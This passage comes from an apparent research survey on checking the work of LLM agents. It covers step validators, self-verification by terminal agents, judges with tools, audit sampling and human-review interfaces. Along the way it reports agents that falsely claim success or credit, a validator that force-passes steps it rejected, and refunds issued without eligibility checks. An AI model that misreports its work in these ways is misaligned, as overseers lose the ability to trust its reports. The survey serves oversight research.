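One AssistantBench question asks for all gyms within half a mile of a park in New York. Suppose the agent's first step is to collect the candidates, and it finds two gyms without checking for others. VALIDATE rejects the list as incomplete, and rejects it again after a second search. The system then passes the step anyway, and later steps treat the two gyms as the full list. Someone reading the certified conditions would think the validator had approved it. Forty percent of certified steps needed a retry,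 but Jeong and colleagues don't say how many of those passed this way. A separate label for forced passes would solve the problem and be easy to add.

The same model also fills all four of SDP's roles in these tests, so VALIDATE may repeat the misreading that led to the mistake. The estimated effect of removing VALIDATE doesn't show how often its verdicts are wrong, because it was calculated on the assumption that they were right. Someone has to check the verdicts directly to find that out.

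### Checking expectations against text and images

Zhu and colleagues audited EOCV, which compares a short description of an action's expected result with the observation. They randomly drew 300 pairs of expectations and observations from each of three tests, and two graduate students labeled each pair as consistent or not. The students initially disagreed on fewer than 1 percent of the pairs.

On the text tests, the automatic comparison made no mistakes on ALFWorld and had 96.46 percent precision and 100 percent recall on ScienceWorld. The ScienceWorld figures are consistent with it wrongly rejecting 4 of 191 sound steps and accepting none of 109 failed ones. On EB-Habitat, the image test, a vision-language model had 89.38 percent precision and 87.07 percent recall.

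The image results are worse than they look, because the model seems to have rejected 24 of 68 sound steps, or 35 percent. Zhu and colleagues divided the 300 pairs into 232 easy cases, where the action had failed and nothing had changed, and 68 hard cases, where it had succeeded. The model judged 202 of the easy cases and 44 of the hard ones correctly. The reported recall equals 202/232, and the reported precision equals 202/226, which implies 24 false rejects. This matches the number of mistakes on the hard cases.

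Precision stayed high only because more than three quarters of the sampled steps had failed. If 10 of every 100 steps had failed, the same model would reject about 9 of them and about 32 of the 90 sound steps, for a precision of around 22 percent.

### Agents that test their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Ten models attempted 89 tasks three times each. In each run, the researchers located the first complete solution and recorded what the agent concluded when it checked that solution. They then repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the task's official tests to determine whether the solution was correct.

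The agents almost always checked their work. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65 percent of the time, but the checks detected only 61.43 percent of the wrong solutions. They passed 90.25 percent of the correct ones, and only 51.52 percent of the solutions that passed were correct.

The last figure depends heavily on how good the agent is. Let a be the share of first solutions that are correct, c the share of correct solutions that pass, and d the share of wrong solutions that the agent detects. Leaving aside the rare checks without a usable result, the share of passes that are correct is

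ac / (ac + (1 − a)(1 − d))

| Agent | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% |

Qwen3.5-9B detected a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did, but its passes were less than half as reliable because it made many more errors. The stronger agents may also make errors that are harder to notice, especially for the model that made them.

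Three language models located the first complete solution and classified the agent's check. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, their labels were 77 to 87 percent accurate. If the models marked the first complete solution too early, unfinished work would count as a wrong solution, so the percentages are not accurate to two decimal places.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) found a similar detection rate for a separate verifier at the end of simulated customer-service runs. The verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong retail runs (61 percent) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17 percent). On airline tasks, it rejected 25 of 41 wrong runs and 7 of 17 correct ones.

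### Judging whether a step was useful

Fan and colleagues tested a more open-ended decision by asking 20 models to label every step in 1,000 runs as correct and useful, as neutral, or as incorrect. A neutral step is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link to a page that no longer exists. Once an agent makes an error, later steps that depend on it also count as incorrect until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

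The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6 percent of the steps. It found the first incorrect step, or correctly found none, in 65.8 percent of the runs. GPT-5.2 matched 70.1 percent of the labels. Based on the label shares in the paper, calling every step correct would have matched roughly 63 percent, so some of the models did little better than that.

The models tended to label steps "correct", often including neutral ones. The judge that looked for credit in single iPhone screenshots was similarly lenient. A validator with this tendency will produce more false accepts than false rejects, and the false accepts are harder to find because nothing in the log flags them.

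### Why the results differ so much

The table compares the tests in which the only possible decisions were to accept or reject. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the validator had to decide | Errors caught | Sound cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a simulator's text reply matches the expectation (ScienceWorld) | 109 of 109 | 4 of 191 (2%) |
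| Whether a picture shows the expected result (EB-Habitat) | 202 of 232 (87%) | 24 of 68 (35%) |
| Whether the agent's own solution is correct (terminal tasks) | 61% | Under 10% |
| Whether a finished retail run is correct | 83 of 137 (61%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |

The text comparisons were very easy and required little understanding of the replies. In one ALFWorld run, the agent expected "You pick up the watch 1 from the drawer 5", and the simulator returned the same sentence. The error message about the closed oven was just as easy to distinguish from the expected result. EOCV also skips actions with unpredictable results, so many of the harder comparisons never reach the validator.

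When the feedback is an image, the validator has to infer whether an action succeeded. In an EB-Habitat run, the agent expected the robot to pick up a pear from the left counter, and the validator had to notice from a picture that there was no pear in the scene. When an action does succeed, the visible change may be small, which would explain why the model rejected so many sound steps.

The terminal agents had a different problem, because nobody told them what to check. One agent had to complete a mathematical proof in Coq, a proof checker. It wrote a proof and ran Coq, which pointed to a faulty line. The agent fixed the line, and the proof passed. An error report like this is reliable because it comes from a program that found something specific. But a pass shows only that the agent's own tests succeeded, and an agent that misunderstood the task may well repeat the mistake in its tests.

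Judging steps was difficult even for people in AgentProcessBench, where two experts labeling the same step disagreed 10.9 percent of the time. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that its verifier agreed less with people about the process than about the outcome in all three settings it tested, and attributed this to process judgments being more subjective.

The conditions in SDP and AgentRx span these levels of difficulty. "The agent's inventory contains a metal pot" is close to the text comparisons, since the simulator lists the inventory. "The chosen candidate fits every clue" is closer to the terminal tasks, because the validator must work out what would count against it. The near-perfect results for EOCV therefore apply only to conditions of the first kind, and a single accuracy figure for a mixture of conditions is a poor guide to accuracy on any one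 of them.

### How errors add up over a run

Even a low error rate per step can make the first rejection in a run a poor guide to the failure. Suppose a validator catches a real error 60 percent of the time, wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound steps, and makes its mistakes independently. These are illustrative rates, with the 60 percent close to the results for terminal agents and retail runs. If the real error is at step n, the first rejection falls on it only if the validator accepts all the earlier steps and then catches the error:

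0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.60

This is 46 percent for an error at step 6 and 23 percent for an error at step 20. With the false alarms described earlier, only about 60 percent of sound ten-step runs would pass without a rejection.

For late errors, reducing false rejects helps more than catching more errors. Raising detection from 60 to 90 percent would increase the 23 percent at step 20 to 34 percent. Lowering false rejects from 5 to 1 percent would increase it to 50 percent, with detection still at 60 percent.

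Detecting an error is easier than locating it. If an error also makes the conditions at the next two steps false, the validator has three chances to flag a false condition. It would flag at least one 94 percent of the time, but often only after the step where the error began.

Retries make a wrong acceptance more likely. SDP allows up to 30 attempts at one condition on ScienceWorld. If the condition stays false and the validator has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting it on each attempt, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 30 attempts is 79 percent.

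A validator's mistakes are rarely independent. If it misreads a sign-up sheet once, it will probably misread it again, and one badly worded condition can cause most of the false rejects. In that case, more than 60 percent of sound ten-step runs would have no false rejects, while a few runs would have several each. This pattern can be seen in error rates for each type of condition, but not in an overall error rate.

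### An audit procedure

1. Save each condition and verdict along with the exact evidence that the validator received.
2. For each type of condition, draw a random sample of accepted verdicts and another of rejected ones.
3. Have people label the samples without seeing the verdicts.
4. Estimate the false-accept and false-reject rates for each type, with an interval for each estimate.
5. Repeat the audit when the validator or the agent changes.

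SDP's record isn't enough for the first step of an audit. The certified trajectory Jeong and colleagues define contains the conditions, the actions and the number of conditions each action satisfied, but no observations. The system keeps failed attempts and the reasons for rejecting them in a separate history. An auditor needs the trajectory, that history, the observations, and a note of any special rule that decided the verdict, such as a forced pass.

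Reviewers tend to look at the rejections, so they have to make a deliberate effort to sample the accepted verdicts. Suppose a validator has accepted 900 conditions and rejected 100, and reviewers check all 100 rejections and 100 of the acceptances.

| Verdict | Total | Checked | Wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 100 | 5 | 45 |
| Rejected | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

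The validator caught 80 of the roughly 125 real violations in the sample and missed the other 45, or 36 percent. It can still seem reliable when it accepts a condition, because only 5 percent of the accepted conditions were false. It wrongly rejected 20 of 875 sound conditions, or about 2 percent. An audit of the rejections alone would have found none of the 45 missed violations.

The sample is also too small for a precise estimate. With 5 errors in 100 accepted conditions, the 95 percent interval for the share of accepted conditions that are false is about 2 to 11 percent, so the validator may have missed between 20 and 56 percent of the violations. Finding 20 errors in 400 accepted conditions would narrow the range for missed violations to between 27 and 46 percent. The airline result in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* is similarly uncertain, since 7 of only 17 correct runs were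 rejected and the false-reject rate could be anywhere from 22 to 64 percent.

*MemGuard* (2026) describes an audit that sampled runs by verdict in this way. Its verifier decides which finished runs an agent should remember as good examples. For every 100 runs in the sample, the researchers aimed for 40 that the verifier had accepted, 32 that it had rejected and 28 where it was uncertain. Two annotators agreed on 724 of the 800 runs, with a kappa of 0.82. The researchers also followed up all 60 false accepts and found that other safeguards would have stopped 38, while the other 22 would have entered the agent's memory as positive examples.

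Reviewers who see the validator's verdict before giving their own may be influenced by it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studies agents that wrongly report success, annotators saw the automatic label only after giving their own. They agreed with it on 91.5 percent of 200 runs. But the researchers had excluded runs that the automatic method called ambiguous, and 11 of the 17 disagreements were runs that an annotator called ambiguous. An audit should include unclear cases and report them separately, since they often indicate a badly worded condition.

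Fan and colleagues showed their annotators labels from three models, along with reference solutions, to make the work easier. They later had a different group label 100 of the runs without the models' labels. This group agreed with the original labels on 84.06 percent of steps, compared with 89.1 percent agreement between the original annotators. Fan and colleagues think the models' labels mostly made the task easier and introduced little bias. The original annotators may also have agreed more often partly because they saw the same model labels. The comparison can't rule out either explanation.

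The last step depends on the agent as much as on the validator. Luo and colleagues found that the share of wrong solutions detected ranged from 49 to 72 percent across models. A team that replaces its validator can first run the new one on the old labeled sample, which takes little effort. If the agent changes, the team needs new samples, because a better agent makes fewer and different errors. The team can also easily insert known faults into sound runs, but Mohammadi's refund-desk judge caught inserted faults far more reliably than real ones, so an audit based only on inserted faults would probably overstate detection.

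### Quotations that a program can check

One way to reduce false accepts is to make the validator show its evidence. In *HYWE* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a judge checks each subgoal of a web task against the recorded text and screenshots, so an agent doesn't get credit for work it only claims to have done. A stricter version would require the validator to quote the text that supports its verdict. A program could then search the saved observation for the quote and reject the verdict if it wasn't there.

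Such a search would catch invented evidence with little extra work, but it wouldn't catch a misreading. In the lunch order, a validator could approve the note "18 people confirmed" by quoting "18 names" from the observation. The quotation is genuine but doesn't support the note. Quotations also can't confirm a condition such as "the agent has not deleted any files", which depends on something being absent from the record. If the observation is a screenshot, a program can't search it for the quoted sentence.

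SDP has a partial version of this check for its question-answering tests, where a language model compares each finding with the paragraph whose title the agent cites. The most common problem was that the agent cited the wrong title for a correct finding, so SDP looks for another paragraph that shares many words with the finding and asks the model again. This lets more correct findings pass, but it also gives wrong findings a second chance to pass.

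### Letting the validator look for itself

A validator that can inspect the environment can check more than the agent's log. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* on 516 agent runs involving web research, files and databases, and office programs. For the files, databases and office programs, they repeated the agent's actions to restore the final state and let the judge examine it with tools. For web research, the judge could open pages. In one run, an agent gave 9 August 2025 as the release date of a report's latest version. A judge without tools couldn't tell whether this was right, but a judge with a browser opened the report's page and found 19 September.

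The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100 for GPT-5 mini at its low reasoning setting.

| Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| All tasks, including files and web research | 59.0 | 72.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by a similar amount, from 64.5 to 77.3 overall. The gains for GPT-5 mini were largest in office programs, probably because a list of clicks reveals little about the finished slide. Database commands and their results are already in the log, so there is less to gain from looking again. More reasoning didn't reliably help, as GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at the medium setting and 73.8 at high.

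Shi and colleagues write that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, above GPT-5 mini's 72.4 with them. A better model can therefore partly make up for not having tools. Each office program has only 24 to 42 runs, so the gains for individual programs are uncertain.

These judges assessed finished work, but a step-level check needs the environment as it was after a particular step. Suppose two people withdraw from the workshop after the agent saves a headcount of 14. A validator that opens the live sheet the next day will count 12 and wrongly reject the note. The check has to run immediately, or the system has to save a copy of the environment after each step.

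### A second model

If the validator is a different model from the agent, the two are less likely to misread something in the same way. Another option is to use two validators, but the error rates then depend on how their verdicts are combined. The table assumes that each validator catches 60 percent of errors, wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound steps, and makes mistakes independently of the other.

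| Rule | First rejection is on the error at step 6 | First rejection is on the error at step 20 | Sound ten-step run has no rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 46% | 23% | 60% |
| Two, and either can reject | 50% | 12% | 36% |
| Two, and both must reject | 36% | 34% | 98% |

If either validator can reject a step, the pair catches 84 percent of errors but also rejects almost 10 percent of sound steps. In long runs, this makes the first rejection less useful than with one validator. If both must reject, the pair misses most errors, but its rejections are much more trustworthy. A team that wants to stop an agent before a payment might prefer the first rule, and one that wants to find out why a long run failed might prefer the second.

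Luo and colleagues trained agents on a stronger model's checks and repairs of the agents' own solutions. Training raised the share of terminal tasks solved by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. The gain is in whole-task success, so better repairs may account for part of it.

Different models can still share mistakes. Both of the judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely, one from Google and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, labeled too many steps as correct. The labeled sample from an audit can show how much two validators' mistakes overlap. If each misses 40 of 100 errors and their mistakes are independent, both should miss about 16 of the same errors. If both miss the same 35, the second validator catches only 5 of the 40 errors the first missed.

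## Do the checks help human reviewers, and what do they cost?

A violation log can make an LLM judge more accurate without helping a human reviewer. The reviewer may skim the log, stop at the first violation, or see that most conditions hold and look no further.

### A checklist with green check marks

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The participants supervised or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

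In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, and the researchers recorded whether each participant and the agent together got the right result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Many participants found the record of the agent's work too long and repetitive to review easily.

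The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, but could also say that they had too little information.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
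|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. In their explanations, several participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met the requirement, a red X meant that the evidence contradicted this, and a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers measured accuracy, time, and confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. The counts below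 are calculated from their published percentages and averages.

| | Original interface | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
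| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface didn't help participants catch more wrong answers. Participants made two more correct judgments with it, both on right answers that had been rejected with the original interface. They caught errors 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface, but the 95 percent interval includes zero. Only the interval for confidence after accepting a wrong answer excludes zero, and only barely.

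Catching the same number of errors in less time would be a benefit by itself, but the change in confidence is a problem because reviewers use their confidence to decide whether to look again or ask a colleague. With the original interface, participants were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so rechecking the answers they doubted would have been a good way to find missed errors. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both.

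The check marks resemble a validator's verdicts, but the researchers made them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The study therefore can't show how people would respond to a validator that compares each claim with the observations. It does suggest that a false accept might make a reviewer more confident. One participant said of the check marks, "It just seems like it's 100% confident." However, the interface had several other new features that could also have raised confidence.

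### Tools that show a run without judging it

Other tools make a run easier to read and leave the judging to the reviewer. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents an early example, AGDebugger, which lets developers return a team of agents to an earlier message, edit it, and see what the agents do next.

Six people used the full tool to diagnose one failed run and a reduced version, without the resets or the overview chart, to diagnose another. They described the errors equally well with both, but five of the six preferred the full tool. They read for about 10 of the 15 minutes before editing anything. Eight other people then tried to steer the agents to the right answer within 30 minutes. Even with a list of the errors, only two succeeded, both by editing messages near the beginning of the run.

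*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts ordinary software debuggers to language agents. It summarizes each model call and tool call in a sentence, shows how the agent changed the code after each tool call, and can pause a live run. In a study of twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates, one group used AgentStepper and the other read the raw logs in a code editor.

| Task | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
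|---|---|---|
| Understanding a run: median score on 14 questions | 64% | 67% |
| Finding the bug in RepairAgent, which repairs code | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 people |
| Finding the bug in ExecutionAgent, which sets up and tests software | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 people |

AgentStepper barely changed how well people understood a run, but the group using it found more bugs. Hutter and Pradel excluded from the bug tasks one person who already knew the two agents. They call the difference in bugs found statistically significant, but for either task alone, chance would produce a gap this large about 24 percent of the time. The AgentStepper group also reported less frustration, averaging 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the other group.

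The RepairAgent bug suggests why AgentStepper might help. A tool call returned a success message for a code change that never took effect. Reviewers could see that the code was unchanged in AgentStepper's display of code changes, while the log contained only the success message. A validator could catch the same bug with the condition "the file contains the proposed change" if it read the file instead of the message.

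Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built HANSEL to reduce how much a reviewer has to read. They found that only about a quarter of the steps in 96 web-agent runs were needed to verify the answer. HANSEL picks out the web pages behind an answer, restores the filters and searches the agent used, and highlights the evidence. In a study with 14 people, correct answers took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with ordinary source links. Participants submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. As with the requirements checklist, the evidence is stronger for a gain in speed than for a gain in accuracy.

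### Has anyone tested step-level verdicts on people?

No published trial appears to have compared reviewers who had written conditions and a verdict at each step with reviewers who had only the log. The closest is an exercise in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Annotators first judged 106 web-agent runs without help, then saw a model-based verifier's score for each success criterion and its verdict on the whole run.

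After seeing the verifier's verdicts, annotators reversed 16.6 percent of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. Their agreement with the verifier rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. The paper attributes the reversals to failures the annotators had missed, which is probably true of many. But some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, which would raise agreement even where the verifier was wrong. The exercise had no control group that took a second look without the verdicts.

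*XAgen* (2025), a tool for people who build multi-agent systems, includes an LLM judge. Several study participants valued the judge for showing which agent was responsible for an error. This suggests that people want such help, but doesn't show that it makes them more accurate.

| System | What the reviewer gets | How step-level checks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Interface by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Requirements for the whole task, marked according to the agent's claims | Verdicts apply to particular steps and come from a validator |
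| AGDebugger | Messages that the reviewer can edit and replay | Each step has a condition and a verdict |
| AgentStepper | Summaries of each step and the resulting code changes | Each step has a condition and a verdict |
| HANSEL | The web pages behind the answer, with highlights | Each step has a condition and a verdict |
| Verifier for web agents | Scores for success criteria and a verdict on the run | Verdicts apply to particular steps |

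A useful trial would compare three groups of reviewers: one with the log alone, one with the conditions and evidence added, and one that also gets the verdicts. It would need correct runs and some wrong verdicts, because overreliance shows up only when the validator is mistaken. Scoring the reviewers would be difficult. *DiLLS* (2026), which tested layered summaries of agent behavior, found it hard to set a correct answer for its participants' diagnoses and asked them for supporting evidence instead. Deliberately inserted faults would avoid that problem but may be easier to find than real ones.

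### The price of a diagnosis

Reading failed runs by hand is slow. Barke and colleagues report that their annotators spent an average of 20 minutes on a τ-bench run, 22 on a run from Flash or the earlier datasets, and 24 on a Magentic-One run. With one reader per run, that comes to 62.5 hours for 170 runs, and the actual total was higher because three people read 30 of them. However, the annotators marked every failure in a run before choosing the critical one, which a developer looking for a single bug wouldn't have to do.

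Barke and colleagues report that their GPT-5 judge cost $0.05 per run on its own, compared with $0.18 for AgentRx in its one-shot mode. Generating the constraints accounted for about 81 percent of the AgentRx cost, or $0.15. They don't give a price for the step-by-step mode, which produced most of the gains in accuracy and needs many more model calls.

The cheaper mode adds little accuracy for its price. Of the 170 runs, the judge identified the right step in about 83 on its own, 86 with the checklist of failure kinds, and 89 with both the checklist and the one-shot violations. The checklist is a fixed text that people wrote once, so the generated constraints account for only about three more correct runs. They cost an extra 13 cents per run, or roughly $7 per additional correct diagnosis, and a difference of three runs could easily be chance.

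Still, at $60 an hour, 13 cents pays for only about eight seconds of a reviewer's time, while a 22-minute review costs $22. The checks would be worth buying if they shortened the average review by more than eight seconds, including the time spent reading the violation log. Nobody has measured whether they do. The judge still named the wrong step in nearly half of the runs, and a plausible but wrong diagnosis could waste several minutes of a reviewer's time. Barke and colleagues warn that people may trust such explanations too much.

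In *PROTEA* (2026), six experienced developers tried a tool for finding and repairing the faulty part of a workflow. Among their priorities before adopting it was evidence that the automatic scores matched human judgment. They also raised concerns about the cost and delay of repeatedly running the evaluation on large test sets. Checks made during a run can sometimes reduce costs, as EOCV did by letting an agent take several actions per model call.

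### Every run, failed runs or a sample

Barke and colleagues suggest cheaper modes for large-scale monitoring and step-by-step analysis for detailed debugging. A team also has to decide which runs to check. Checking only failed runs costs the least and suits AgentRx, whose judge treats every run as failed. But outside a benchmark, a team often doesn't know which runs failed. Runs that look successful can also contain serious faults, such as the refunds issued without an eligibility check in Mohammadi's simulation.

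Suppose a service handles 10,000 runs a week, of which 1,000 are known failures. At $0.18 per run, checking only the failures would cost $180 a week, and checking every run would cost $1,800. Following up on the results would cost more. If the validator wrongly flagged 2 percent of the other 9,000 runs, reviewers would spend 66 hours on 180 false alarms, at 22 minutes each.

Checks written in code, such as comparing the number of lunches ordered with the number of confirmed guests, cost almost nothing to run and can cover every run. They are most valuable before an action that the agent can't undo. Checks that need a language model's judgment make more sense for runs known to have failed and a random sample of the others. Sampling is a poor safeguard against rare but serious faults. A sample of 100 runs has an 87 percent chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 2 percent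 of runs, but only about a 10 percent chance if the fault affects one run in a thousand.

Estimating how well automatic labels match human judgment across all runs requires a random sample. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer checked automatic labels on agent runs, choosing many of the runs because a detector had flagged them. The resulting agreement describes only the runs the reviewer chose, as acknowledged in the paper, so two annotators labeled 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing any earlier labels. For the detector meant to recognize whether an agent had verified its work, kappa was 0.28 with one annotator and −0.18 with the other. Kappa between the two annotators was only 0.29, so the detector may not have been the main problem. A team that gets this result should define "verified its work" more precisely before it pays for more labels.
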